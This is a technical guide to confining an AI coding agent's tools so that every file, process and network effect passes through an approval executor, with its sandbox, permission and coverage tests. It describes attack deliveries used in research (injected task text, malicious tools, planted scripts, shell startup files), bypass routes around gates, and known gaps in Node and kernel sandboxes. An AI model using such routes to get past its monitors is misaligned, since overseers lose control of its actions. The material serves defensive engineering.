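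A TypeScript runtime could run `eslint.boundary.js` on code the model has just written, but a linter designed to catch accidental violations is weak protection when hostile text may have influenced the model. That code also needs to run in a sandbox.

### Checking third-party packages

The formatting library in `write_report` is on the import list, but the linter doesn't read the library's source. Teams usually can't apply their own lint rules to packages, since a package may have a good reason to open files. But they can check which powers a package has and whether an update adds any.

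Capslock is designed to show which packages can do things like start programs or open files. Its website has a sample report on a Go project with about 45 packages, one of which can start other programs. This is expected, because that package is a Git library that sometimes runs the `git` command. The site compares it with malicious code from a 2022 attack, in which a small start-up function could run programs, open files, use the network and change system settings. The code sent environment variables over the network and executed commands from a remote server. None of those abilities is suspicious alone, but few start-up functions need all of them.

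Capslock's report also has categories such as `UNANALYZED` and `REFLECT` (code that inspects or calls other code at run time). Findings in these categories are signs that the call graph may be incomplete.

Developers can look up the Capslock results for a Go package before they add it. McClintock and Dethridge explain in *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev* that Google runs the analysis centrally and publishes the results, so package maintainers don't have to do anything.

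Reporting a package's capabilities doesn't stop the package from using them. When Google introduced *Capslock* (2023), it announced plans to let maintainers set and enforce limits for their packages, but the project's site still presents Capslock as an analysis tool. git-pkgs' *capcheck* (2026) adds a merge check on top of Capslock. A team stores the current list of capabilities in its repository, and the check fails if the code or one of its dependencies gains a new one. If a formatting library started opening network connections, the check would fail until a reviewed change added that capability to the list.

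This catches changes between versions. If a package was already malicious when the team first made the list, its powers are part of the baseline, so someone has to read the first report carefully.

Capslock has versions for Go, Java and Rust, but not for JavaScript. For Node programs, LavaMoat, an open-source tool from the MetaMask cryptocurrency wallet team, can limit what each package has access to. It scans a program's dependencies and writes a policy file that lists the built-in modules, global names and other packages each dependency uses. When the program runs, LavaMoat loads each package in a separate compartment that contains only what the policy lists for it.

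If the formatting library doesn't use `fs` today, its policy has no entry for `fs`, so LavaMoat refuses if an update tries to load that module. This is close to the loader in Miller's design.

LavaMoat trusts the application's own code, so it doesn't replace the lint rules for tools. It also can't confine a native add-on or a separate process. As with capcheck, the generated policy describes what the packages already do, and a person has to decide whether to allow it.

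Packages can also run code before the program starts, because npm has traditionally run their installation scripts. *Blocking Install Scripts Is Not a Silver Bullet*, from NodeSource, which sells software and support for Node, explains that npm 12 turns these scripts off by default, including the automatic step that compiles native add-ons. It also points out that malicious code can instead run when the program loads the package. The new default still helps, because a team now has to approve each package before it can run code during installation.

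### Permission models in Node and Deno

Node can also restrict a whole process, whichever package makes the call. If an operator starts it with `--permission`, Node blocks access to files, the network, other processes, worker threads and native add-ons unless a further option allows it. Node's main program file remains readable. The example agent could start its tools like this:

```sh
node --permission --allow-fs-read=/opt/agent/tools /opt/agent/tools/main.js
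```

The tools can read their own code, but saving a cache file directly causes an error. They send typed requests through standard output to the executor, a separate process that performs the approved actions.

The separate process is necessary because Node's permissions apply to every module in a process. If the executor and the tools share a process, `read_logs` also has every permission that `perform` needs. A Node program can drop permissions after start-up, but this is irreversible and would also remove them from the executor.

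A team can run its existing tools with `--permission-audit` to find out which permissions they use. In this mode, Node reports the operations it would have blocked and lets them continue.

Node's *Permissions* documentation calls the system a "seat belt" for trusted code and gives no guarantee against malicious code. It also describes several gaps that affect the command above:

- Node follows symbolic links out of permitted folders, so `/opt/agent/tools` should contain none.
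- The permission checks don't fully cover files that are already open, so the executor shouldn't pass any to the tools process.
- A restricted process can make another Node process under the same user account open its debugging interface, so the tools and the executor should have separate accounts.
- A worker thread can lose its parent's restrictions if the program sets its start-up options, so a tools process shouldn't have permission to create workers.

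Deno, another JavaScript runtime, blocks access to files, the network, environment variables and other processes by default. Forgetting an option therefore makes the tools fail instead of leaving them unrestricted, as it would in Node. Rules that deny access also override rules that allow it. But the `--allow-all` option turns the protection off completely, and it's a tempting way to fix a permission error.

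Deno can ask the user for permission while a program is running, but that permission covers access to a resource, such as a file or a network address, not a particular tool call. Someone who approves access to `reports/failures.md` hasn't approved the text that a tool is about to write there. A team should therefore keep the approval prompt in the executor and start Deno with `--no-prompt`, so that any attempt by a tool to access a resource directly fails.

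Deno grants permissions to the whole process, so every package in a program has the same ones. It doesn't limit running more code with those permissions, including code that the program creates from text. The tools and the executor therefore need separate processes in Deno as well.

Neither runtime can confine everything that an approved command starts. According to an older edition of the Deno manual, programs started with `--allow-run` don't have the same security restrictions as the Deno process. That would include `npm test`.

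## Operating-system restrictions beneath the executor

Lint rules don't restrict what a package, a native add-on or the process behind `run_tests` does at run time. The operating system can restrict all three, because any program must make a system call, a request to the operating system's kernel, to open a file, start a process or connect to a network. The kernel can block these calls from the tools while still allowing them from the executor.

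If someone forgets the approval check for `read_logs`, kernel restrictions make its cache-file write fail the first time the tool runs, and the developer sees an error. Without them, the tool would save the file and nobody would notice. Khan makes the same point about tools that nobody connected to SoundGate.

### A tools process with no access of its own

The tools can run in a separate process that can only send requests to the executor. On Linux, the executor can start that process with bubblewrap (`bwrap`), a small program that gives another program a restricted view of the machine:

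```sh
bwrap --unshare-all --die-with-parent --new-session --clearenv \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --ro-bind /opt/agent/tools /opt/agent/tools \
  --proc /proc --dev /dev --remount-ro / \
  /usr/bin/node /opt/agent/tools/main.js
```

`--unshare-all` separates the process from the machine's network and from other processes. `--clearenv` removes environment variables. The `--ro-bind` options mount Node, the system libraries and the tools' own code as read-only. The project folder isn't mounted, so the tools can't access it.

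A request to save last night's test failures now goes through these steps:

1. The model calls `write_report`. The executor sends the tool's name and arguments to the tools process through a pipe, a one-way channel between two processes.
2. The tools process runs `plan` and replies with a request to write `reports/failures.md`.
3. The executor parses the reply as untrusted text, applies its rules and asks a person if necessary.
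4. The executor writes the file with its own permissions and returns the result to the model.

If `read_logs` tries to save its cache file directly, the kernel returns "read-only file system". A tool can still start a program from `/usr`, but that program inherits the same limits. Node's `--permission` option can block the program from starting.

`run_tests` needs its own sandbox because the executor starts `npm test`, and the tests would otherwise inherit the executor's access. A second `bwrap` command can mount the project read-only, add one writable scratch folder and block network access. Tests that need a real server will then fail, and the team has to decide whether to allow that server.

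Tools that run in the same process share memory, so a hostile package could send the executor a request under another tool's name. A tool from an unknown author should therefore run in its own process with its own pipe, which lets the executor identify the source of each request.

### The Linux mechanisms

Bubblewrap relies on features of the Linux kernel that a runtime can also use directly. Khan tested four mechanisms with SoundGate:

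| Mechanism | What the kernel checks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network namespace | whether the process has a route to the destination | files, local sockets and shared memory |
| eBPF hooks | the address of each connection or message | files, local sockets and shared memory |
| seccomp filter | the system call and its numeric arguments | differences between one path and another |
| Landlock rules | the folder that a file is in | any type of access the rules don't mention |

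**Network namespaces** give a group of processes its own network interfaces and routes. If the only interface is loopback, which a machine uses to talk to itself, the processes can't reach any other machine. Khan reran the tests of five Python frameworks in such a namespace, with SoundGate running inside it. The gate still blocked the late, duplicate and parallel effects, and an attempt to connect directly to an outside machine failed with "Network is unreachable".

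SoundGate leaves the effect to the tool's wrapper, so if the wrapper runs in a process with no outside route, it can't send an email even after someone approves it. Khan's framework tests used no outside services, so the problem didn't arise. The example executor avoids it by performing the action itself, outside the namespace.

**eBPF hooks** are small programs that an administrator loads into the kernel, which runs them at chosen points. Khan attached four of them to a cgroup, a set of processes that Linux manages together. They run when a process in the cgroup opens a connection or sends a message without one, over IPv4 or IPv6, and each allows only the gate's address. On Linux 6.8, the kernel refused every other destination that Khan tried, and the gate remained reachable.

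Khan prefers these hooks where the kernel supports them, because the process can keep its ordinary network setup. The example's tools need no network, so a namespace is simpler. Khan also advises blocking io_uring, a separate Linux interface for submitting operations, in case a kernel version doesn't run the hooks for connections made through it.

**seccomp** filters system calls. A process can't remove a filter once it has loaded one, and any process it starts inherits the filter. The filter can block calls that open a file for writing, but it can't read the file's path, because the program passes the path as a memory address. seccomp alone therefore can't allow writing in some directories and block it in others.

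Khan used seccomp to block effects that don't need the network. A test program tried to write a file, open a local socket and create shared memory. All three attempts succeeded without the filter and failed with it, and the filtered program could still submit effects to the gate. The test made one attempt of each kind, so it confirms that the filter works but doesn't show whether other routes exist.

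**Landlock**, part of Linux since version 5.13, lets a process restrict its own access to individual folders without administrator rights. When Khan limited a tool to writing in its own working folder, the kernel allowed a write there and refused writes to a shared folder and to another location. The rules didn't limit reading, so a tool could still have read a password and included it in a report. The `bwrap` command above prevents this by hiding private folders from the tool.

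### What stays trusted

These limits depend on the kernel. Khan doesn't cover tools that exploit a kernel bug or gain administrator rights. A team that runs hostile code and needs protection from kernel bugs can put the tools in a virtual machine, which has its own kernel.

The executor must still be trusted, because it has the access that the tools have lost. It reads messages from a process that may be hostile, so its parser has to be as reliable as its rules. Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to analyse applies to both.

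The configuration is easier to get wrong. One extra writable folder may let a tool change a script that another program runs later. The limits may also fail to take effect. Khan checked for this before the Landlock test by denying all writes and confirming that a write failed. If the kernel had ignored Landlock, the later results would have been meaningless. The executor can run the same check at start-up and refuse to load any tools if the write succeeds.

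### Boundaries and approvals in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has separate sandbox and approval settings. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the sandbox sets the technical boundaries, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing them. The boundaries also apply to programs that a command starts, such as Git or a test runner.

As of May 2026, the Codex documentation describes three common sandbox modes. `read-only` lets Codex inspect files. `workspace-write` also lets it edit the current folder and run ordinary commands there, without network access by default. `danger-full-access` removes the limits. The approval policies are `untrusted`, which asks before running any command outside a trusted set; `on-request`, which asks when Codex needs to cross the sandbox boundary; and `never`.

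The combinations work like this for a coding agent:

| Sandbox and approval policy | Edit a project file | Run a command that needs the network |
|---|---|---|
| `read-only`, `on-request` | asks | asks |
| `read-only`, `never` | can't | can't |
| `workspace-write`, `on-request` | edits without asking | asks |
| `workspace-write`, `never` | edits without asking | can't, by default |
| `danger-full-access`, `never` | edits without asking | runs without asking |

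Codex can be tightly confined or not confined at all under the `never` approval setting, so a user who turns off prompts to avoid interruptions should keep the sandbox on.

Codex can overwrite `reports/failures.md` inside the workspace without a prompt, whereas the example executor applies its rules to every write. OpenAI says this reduces approval fatigue. It also means that nobody reviews a bad edit before it happens. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* reduces this risk by recommending `workspace-write` only for folders under version control, where a user can usually restore earlier text, and `read-only` for others.

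Even inside the workspace, Codex keeps `.git` read-only, along with `.codex` and `.agents` where those folders exist. Git can run programs stored in `.git`, so an agent able to edit that folder could leave code that later runs outside the sandbox.

Codex uses `bwrap` and seccomp on Linux, Seatbelt (the system's built-in sandbox) on macOS, and another implementation on Windows. If `bwrap` is missing on Linux, Codex tries a bundled helper and displays a warning if the helper can't create the isolation it needs. The sandbox may also fail inside a Docker container. OpenAI suggests relying on the container's limits in that case, but warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

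Turning on network access for commands gives them unrestricted access unless the user also turns on a proxy that checks destinations. The proxy allows no outside hosts until the user lists them. OpenAI's Codex cloud first runs a setup phase, which installs packages and can use secrets. It then removes the secrets and starts the agent with the network off by default.

Actions in outside apps aren't local system calls, so the sandbox can't check what the remote service does. Codex always asks for approval before running a connected tool whose own label marks it as destructive. This works only if the label is accurate, and KAIJU's impact numbers have the same weakness. An operator should therefore review the labels of any tool that can delete or send something.

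An approval prompt at the sandbox boundary can go to a reviewer model instead of a person. The model reviews only actions that already need approval, and it doesn't widen the sandbox. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

### Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code combines permission rules with an optional sandbox. According to UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing*, the rules apply to tool calls, while the sandbox limits shell commands and every process they start. Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The main difference is that Codex turns its sandbox on by default, while the slides describe Claude Code's as off until the user enables it with `/sandbox`.

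Without the sandbox, denying Claude's `Read` tool access to a folder of private keys doesn't stop a shell command from reading it. According to the slides, the sandbox limits file writes and network access, so a team that turns it on should also confirm that shell commands can't read the keys, or keep the keys off the machine.

Codex has a beta feature, permission profiles, that is meant to replace the sandbox settings. UT Austin warns that if the old settings are still in the configuration file, Codex uses those and ignores the profiles. After changing either product's configuration, a user can test the change by asking the agent to write one file outside the permitted folders, refusing the prompt, and confirming that no file appears.

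### Judging each system call

A fixed sandbox applies the same limits throughout a task. In Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, the limits instead depend on what the agent is trying to do. AgentBouncer uses seccomp to pause system calls that involve files, processes or the network, and passes them to a separate program before the kernel carries them out. That program decides each one in this order:

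1. It looks for an earlier decision on the same request in the same run.
2. It checks a fixed list of 60 permissions, such as running system programs and discarding output.
3. It checks whether an earlier decision allowed everything in the same folder or under the same web address.
4. If none of these settles the request, a language model judges whether the request is safe and how necessary it is for the task. The less necessary the request seems, the surer the model has to be that it is safe.

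A network connection shows only an address and usually carries encrypted data, so AgentBouncer sends all outside traffic through a proxy that can read the web address and, for web requests, the content.

Joos and Pradel paired 85 attack goals with real bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They delivered each attack in four ways: text in the task description, a malicious tool, a planted script, and code in the repository's tests. One tool checked a patch as it was supposed to, but also deleted a system file that holds group passwords. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion and let the rest of the tool run, so the agent still fixed the bug.

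| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, of 340 | Tasks solved without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% |
| AgentBouncer without its model | 0% | 8.2% |
| AgentSentinel, which reacts after each event | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| Llama Guard, checking each tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% |

AgentBouncer did not measurably reduce task success. An average task took 108 seconds instead of 60 and cost 38% more, an increase of less than half a cent. AgentSentinel also monitors what commands do, but it stops a process only after a suspicious event, and in 24 attacks the full damage had happened by then. An approval check therefore has to hold the system call, not just report it.

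The version without the model blocked every attack but solved few tasks, mainly because its fixed list didn't allow the agent to edit the repository. Any practical sandbox for coding would allow that, so the result shows that a list written without the task in mind can be far too strict, not that fixed limits are unworkable.

Thirty-six attacks got through AgentBouncer. Most were a single step that looked harmless by itself, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. Five wrote malicious code into a file that runs when a user opens a terminal; the model that judges the calls received the file's path but not the text being written. Including the text might help, as Joos and Pradel suggest. Attacks that began with text in the task description succeeded twice as often as the others, partly because the model also receives that description. A model like this can catch attacks inside the permitted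 area, but a team running hostile code still needs fixed limits around that code.

### Rules about sequences of actions

Some rules depend on what happened earlier, such as running the tests before committing code. In Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, an agent writes rules in a small language and the kernel enforces them with eBPF. Adapted to the TypeScript project, one of their examples looks like this:

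```text
source AGENT = exec "claude"
rule tests-before-commit:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
    if AGENT unless after exec "npm" "test" exits 0
    since write "**/*.ts"
    because "Run `npm test` before committing."
```

ActPlane attaches a label to the agent's process and passes it on to any process the agent starts and any file it writes. The rule therefore still applies if the commit happens inside a script. `block` suits an approval check better than `kill` because it refuses the system call beforehand, while `kill` stops the process after the event. The agent can add stricter rules later but can't weaken those loaded before it started.

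Zheng and colleagues tested 38 rules from real projects on 190 recorded tasks, 114 of which broke a rule. ActPlane led to the right outcome in 75.8% of the 190, compared with 45% to 49% for three systems that check tool calls. Most of the difference came from actions inside scripts.

ActPlane detected about the same share of violations whether or not its error gave the rule's reason, but the agent went on to comply in 98% of detected cases when the reason was included, compared with 31% after a bare denial. Including reasons also raised the number of wrongful interventions in permitted work from 1 to 18, mostly because of rules that were too broad. For the example agent, "read-only file system" is a poor message to return to the model, so the executor can add that tools must return a write request.

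ActPlane slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel by up to 8.4%. In a separate test of 361 workplace tasks, it prevented 78 of the 106 unsafe outcomes that occurred without it. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that were safe without it, so a team would need to test its rules on ordinary work before enforcing them.

### What a person can approve

System calls are poorly suited to approval prompts. An average task in Joos and Pradel's test produced 28,167 decisions. At one second each, a person would need almost eight hours to approve less than two minutes of work. The fixed list settled nearly 97% of the decisions, and reusing earlier ones left only about eight for the model to evaluate. Even those can be unclear, since "Write to `~/.bashrc`" could describe a requested settings change or the start of an attack.

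Adding the task and the agent's explanation makes an approval request easier to understand, but a misled model can write a convincing explanation. Showing the command's combined effect is more useful. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and university researchers, finds this effect by running each command on a disposable copy of the files and holding its outgoing network requests at a proxy. It turns the command's system calls into a short list of actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload that one", then keeps or discards the changes according to a policy.

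The policy takes earlier commands into account. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a secret inventory over it and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second. A person who saw only the command would have no reason to treat the two uploads differently.

In tests on two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack that its tracing covered and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The tests excluded attacks that used untraced services, such as databases, and attacks that broke no data-flow rule. Sistla and colleagues use a policy to make the decision, but the same list of actions could go into an approval prompt. That would suit file changes better than network requests, because a server may stop waiting long before a person answers.

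The objection is therefore a good reason not to ask people about system calls, but not a reason to avoid enforcing limits on them. For `write_report`, the person can approve the path and text in the executor, and the kernel can keep the tool from writing anywhere else. For `npm test`, the person can approve the command together with its sandbox, which sets the folders it can write to and the servers it can reach. If the tests try something outside those limits, the kernel should block it without prompting the person, and the executor can propose a new run with wider limits for the person to approve.

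## Testing whether any route avoids the executor

The executor, the lint rules and the kernel limits each close some routes to the disk, but a team still needs evidence that none is left open. Complete mediation means that no route avoids the executor, so no single test can confirm it. The team can list the routes it knows of, test that each one goes through the executor or fails, and compare the executor's log with an independent record of what happened on the machine.

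### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of observed side effects that have a matching executor record:

```text
coverage = side effects with a matching record / all observed side effects
```

The observations have to come from outside the executor, usually from a trace of system calls, because the executor can't log an action that never reached it. The invented log below shows one run of the example agent before the team put the tools in a sandbox.

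| | Process | Side effect in the kernel trace | Executor record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | executor | wrote `reports/failures.md` | call 1: write, allowed |
| 2 | tools | wrote `logs/cache.json` | none |
| 3 | executor | started `npm test` | call 2: start, allowed |
| 4 | npm | started the test runner | call 2, indirectly |
| 5 | test runner | wrote `scratch/results.json` | call 2, indirectly |
| 6 | executor | wrote `reports/summary.md` | call 3: write, allowed |

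The approval for `npm test` included its sandbox, so effects 4 and 5 match call 2 as long as they stayed inside that sandbox. Five of the six effects then have a record, so coverage is 83%. Coverage falls to three of six, or 50%, if only the actions the executor performed itself count. Both figures are worth reporting because the difference shows how much of the coverage depends on the sandbox.

Effect 2 is the cache file from `read_logs`. Any unmatched effect like this one should fail the test, whatever the coverage percentage. If the agent wrote another hundred approved reports, coverage would rise to 105 out of 106, or 99%, but `read_logs` would still write its cache without approval.

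The test should match an effect to a record only if both have the same kind of action and the same resolved path, and the effect falls between the executor's two log entries for that call. Each write record should match at most one write, so that a single approval can't account for two. If an effect matches a refused call, the gate has failed, even though a record exists. If an allowed write has no effect in the trace, either the write failed or the tracer missed it. The executor's writes to its own log need a fixed exemption.

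Testers also have to state which check a coverage figure refers to. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode evaluated 160 of 253 state-changing actions, or 63%. The other 93 were file edits inside the project, which Claude Code allows by rule, without the classifier, because developers can review them through version control. A permission rule therefore covered these edits, but people who turn on automatic mode may assume that the classifier checks them.

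The study used deliberately ambiguous operations tasks, so the share could be quite different in ordinary coding. Ji and colleagues point out that version control is a weaker safeguard when the project folder contains files that control running systems. A team can add a separate "ask" rule for those files.

Yu (2026) describes a runtime for software agents in *Metis* and cites this study to argue that a gate must report which of the routes to an effect it checks.

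### Listing the effects and their routes

The first step is to list the kinds of side effect. Santos-Grueiro organizes this list by sink, meaning an endpoint that produces a side effect. For each kind of sink, the list gives the operations that must go through the gate and a check that other routes don't work:

| Sink | What must go through the gate | Check on other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Files | writing, deleting, moving and generating files | direct file calls and helper functions fail or go through a wrapper |
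| Shell and processes | commands built by trusted code, with their folder, environment and sandbox | raw command text from an untrusted source doesn't run |
| Network and APIs | the address, recipient, method and protection against repeats | other client libraries need the same permission |
| Repositories | patches, branches, pull requests and build workflows | an approved patch doesn't apply to a different starting commit |
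| Memory | storing, retrieving, summarizing and repairing entries | entries with missing or outdated source labels fail |
| Other agents and bots | the recipient, its task and its permissions | copied text counts as untrusted again when another agent reads it |
| Packages and builds | dependencies, registries, workflows and install scripts | install scripts and workflows need their own authorization |

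If a deployment leaves a route outside the gate, Santos-Grueiro claims no integrity for that route.

The first version of such a list is likely to have gaps. An audit of Santos-Grueiro's own policies for 24 sinks initially produced 18 findings, nine of them high severity. Some policies left out content that can change what a program does, and some allowed untrusted text in too many places. The final audit found no blockers, but Santos-Grueiro warns that policies written by other people need their own review.

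The second step is to draw a graph of the routes to each effect. Its nodes are tools, wrappers, processes and any stored files that another program acts on later. For writing a project file, the example agent's graph has at least these routes:

```text
write_report -> executor -> project file
tool code -> file library -> project file
tool code -> new process -> project file
run_tests -> executor -> npm -> test runner -> project file
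hook -> file library -> project file
```

`write_report` uses the intended route. The tools' sandbox should close both routes that start from tool code, and the read-only project folder in the sandbox for `npm test` should stop the test runner from writing there. If hooks run in the same process as the executor, only a lint rule closes their route, which makes it the weakest part of the graph. The team could fix this weakness by moving the hooks into the tools process. A call graph of the source code wouldn't show all of this, because it ends where another program starts.

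Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, define when such a graph has no gap. In simplified form, an action *a* is closed under this condition:

```text
Closed(a) ⇔ for every available route r:
            if r can produce the same effect as a,
            then r passes the authorization check for a, or r fails
```

The definition is based on effects, not tool names. In a graph with one entry per tool, a file tool and a command tool could appear unrelated even if both can change the same file.

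Li and colleagues built SpecHarness, a runtime that turns an agent's instructions into requirements that a program can check. Its guarantee to block an action in advance covers only closed actions. It enforces other requirements by checking the result afterwards, and only where the effects stay isolated.

### Testing each route

Every route that should be closed needs a test that tries it and expects it to fail. These two tests cover a direct write by tool code:

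```ts
const path = "reports/probe.md";
const fullPath = join(project, path);

test("tool code can't write the file directly", async () => {
  const output = await runAsTool(`
    import { writeFile } from "node:fs/promises";
    await writeFile(${JSON.stringify(fullPath)}, "probe").then(
      () => console.log("written"),
      (error) => console.log(error.code),
    );
  `);
  assert.match(output, /^(ENOENT|EROFS)\n$/);
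  assert.equal(existsSync(fullPath), false);
});

test("the executor can write the same file", async () => {
  await execute({ name: "write_report", args: { path, text: "probe" } }, session);
  assert.equal(readFileSync(fullPath, "utf8"), "probe");
});
```

`runAsTool` runs the code with the same `bwrap` command that the real tools use and returns the code's output. `project` is a temporary copy of the project, and `session` has a rule that allows writes under `reports/`.

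The first test requires the direct write to fail with either `ENOENT` (the folder doesn't exist inside the sandbox) or `EROFS` (the file system is read-only). If the sandbox failed to start Node, the output would be empty and the test would fail. The test also checks for the file from outside the sandbox. The second test is a control that confirms the executor can write to exactly the same path, since a direct write to a misspelt folder would also fail.

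Direct access is the easiest route to think of, and testing it alone isn't enough. Li and colleagues ran 1,628 tests in eight classes on the parts of SpecHarness that might qualify for its no-bypass promise. All 220 direct-access tests gave the correct result, but tests of less direct routes found 11 bypasses:

| Class of test | Cases | Bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| Subprocesses | 132 | 4 |
| Path handling | 264 | 3 |
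| Alternative routes | 176 | 2 |
| Fallback routes | 176 | 2 |
| Direct access | 220 | 0 |
| Malformed requests, and tokens that are out of date or have the wrong scope | 660 | 0 |

All 11 bypasses were on surfaces that Li and colleagues then excluded from the promise, so the promise no longer covers any surface with a known bypass. This follows from the exclusion rule, which removes the promise from any surface with an unresolved bypass. New tests, written after the exclusions, would be better evidence about the remaining surfaces.

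The promise also covers only 110 (44%) of the 250 mandatory requirements that SpecHarness enforces. Those 110 qualified for closure-audited checks before the action, while SpecHarness checks the other 140 after the effect. One surface can support several requirements, so the 11 bypasses don't correspond one-to-one with those 140. Checking afterwards may be good enough for a report that the executor can restore, but it's too late for an email that has already been sent.

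A test also has to run the tools to show that a route is covered. Yu tested Metis with one permitted and one forbidden change on each of five routes: the built-in write tool, the shell, an alias, a tool server, and a tool server loaded by a plugin. The gate decided correctly in all ten cases, but the test checked only those decisions and never ran the tools, so it can't show that every tool call passes through the gate before it takes effect. Yu lists running the actions in a sandbox and comparing the resulting changes as future work. In the example agent, a test can do this by calling `execute` and then inspecting the temporary project.

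Yu tested sub-agents with and without their protections, a control that other teams could copy. With the permission gate and the restricted tool list in place, the runtime blocked an unauthorized effect and hid all five tools the sub-agent wasn't supposed to have. When Yu removed both protections, the effect went through and all five tools became visible. The test can therefore detect a failure, but it doesn't show which protection was necessary.

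### Comparing kernel traces with decision records

A trace of the whole run may reveal routes around the executor that nobody thought to test. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) presents a framework for measuring which of an agent's actions a control checks, using a kernel trace as the reference.

Toyoda and colleagues list 15 routes from an agent to an effect and eight positions for a control, ranging from no control to the kernel. guardscope first predicts from a control's source code which routes it can check. It then runs a fixed set of 15 actions, which use only four of the 15 routes:

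1. It starts the agent and the control, and sends one action that the policy must refuse. The run continues only if the control refuses the action and logs the refusal. A control that has started but isn't working yet would otherwise look like one with poor coverage.
2. It replays the 15 actions without a language model, so every run is the same.
3. It collects the control's records and the trace from Tracee, a separate kernel sensor.
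4. It compares the two and labels each action "checked", "bypassed" or "prevented". "Prevented" means that something other than the policy stopped the action, such as a network block. If the control reports a refusal, guardscope confirms that the trace contains no such effect.

In the invented log, the tools' sandbox would prevent effect 2, so coverage would be five out of five.

The main tests used the agent Pi with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, Pi's own permission checks, and ActPlane, the kernel control described earlier. A gateway for HTTP tool servers checked only the calls to those servers. Pi's permission checks covered all seven tool calls in the workload, but the other eight actions, including file writes and process starts, took effect unchecked, even with the gateway added.

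ActPlane checked seven of those eight actions but none of the seven tool calls, so its coverage was also seven out of 15, or 47%. By these counts, Pi's checks and ActPlane together would miss one action, a network message that ActPlane's current hooks don't cover. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different layers, but they don't report running these two together.

Toyoda and colleagues describe the runs as confirming their predictions, but for ActPlane that is hard to accept as stated. Their prediction table marks tool-server calls as checked in the kernel, and ActPlane checked none of them. They explain that the table shows what a kernel control could check with enough hooks. The gap between the table and the result is a good reason for teams to test the control they have installed instead of relying on its position in a diagram.

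The results seem to depend little on the agent program or hardware. OpenClaw gave the same counts as Pi in the one position where Toyoda and colleagues tested both, and two types of processor gave the same counts in five positions. But the findings for the 11 routes that the workload didn't use, such as scheduled jobs and processes that outlive a tool call, come only from analysis.

A kernel trace also has limits as a reference, because it doesn't identify the tool behind an action or contain the text of a write, and it includes unrelated programs. guardscope partly works around these limits by giving test actions known targets. The example agent's tests can likewise use a different file name for every action, so a match doesn't depend only on timing. Each run should also include one deliberate write that has no executor record. If the comparison doesn't report it, the tracer or the matching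 code is broken.

### What a clean result leaves open

A tool may still be able to bypass the executor even if every test passes and every effect in the trace has an executor record, because the trace covers only the kinds of effect that the team chose to record. If it records file writes but not messages to other programs on the same machine, a tool could send a message that makes another program write the file. SpecHarness has the same limit, since its guarantee doesn't cover undeclared outside channels or effects that it can't observe. Actions inside a remote service don't appear in the local trace either, so the team has to compare the executor's records with the service's own log.

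Tracing covers only the routes that run during the test. A package may write a file only when it encounters an error or a very large report, so a trace of ordinary runs would miss that write. The team can add failed calls, retries, cancellations and restarts to the workload, because runtimes often handle these in separate code.

Coverage also doesn't measure whether the decision was right. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude Code to run a deployment tool. Claude Code's automatic mode allowed the command, and the tool also overwrote the project's source code. If the example executor had approved that command, the overwrite could count as covered, because an approved process made it. To catch this, the team has to compare the effects with what the approval permitted, such as a list of writable folders. The paper's proposed approver gets a report of the effects from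 a trial run, much as Tether does.

### Rerunning the tests

A coverage result applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. SpecHarness records the version of everything its own evidence depends on, and marks the evidence as stale when any of those things changes. Li and colleagues tested this with 248 deliberate changes. SpecHarness invalidated all the affected evidence, whereas without this feature it would have accepted outdated evidence after every change.

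The example team can store each coverage report with digests of the tool code, the executor, the package lockfile and the sandbox settings, along with the versions of Node and the kernel. If any of these changes, the report is out of date and the tests have to run again. The kernel version is included because a control may depend on it. Toyoda and colleagues got ActPlane to load on one kernel version after it had failed on two others.

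When someone adds a tool, a short test can make sure that they don't forget its routes:

```ts
test("every tool has route tests", () => {
  assert.deepEqual(
    [...tools.keys()].sort(),
    Object.keys(routeTests).sort(),
  );
});
```

`routeTests` maps each tool's name to its tests. The developer adds the tool's effects to the list and its routes to the graph, writes a test for each route that should be closed, and runs the tool with tracing on. A reviewer still has to check that the tests cover the whole graph, because this test passes even if a tool's entry is empty.

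A new or updated dependency can change an existing tool's behavior even if the tool's own code stays the same. The team should rerun the tests for every process that loads the package and trace the package's installation. If the trace shows an attempt at a new kind of effect, the build should fail, as it does with capcheck, even if the sandbox blocked the attempt.

A scheduled test run can catch many changes that don't pass through the repository, such as a kernel update on the server or a new version of a remote tool. The team can also compare traces with executor records in production, where the agent handles inputs that the test workload doesn't include. If a trace shows an effect with no matching executor record, the team should close the route and add a test for it.
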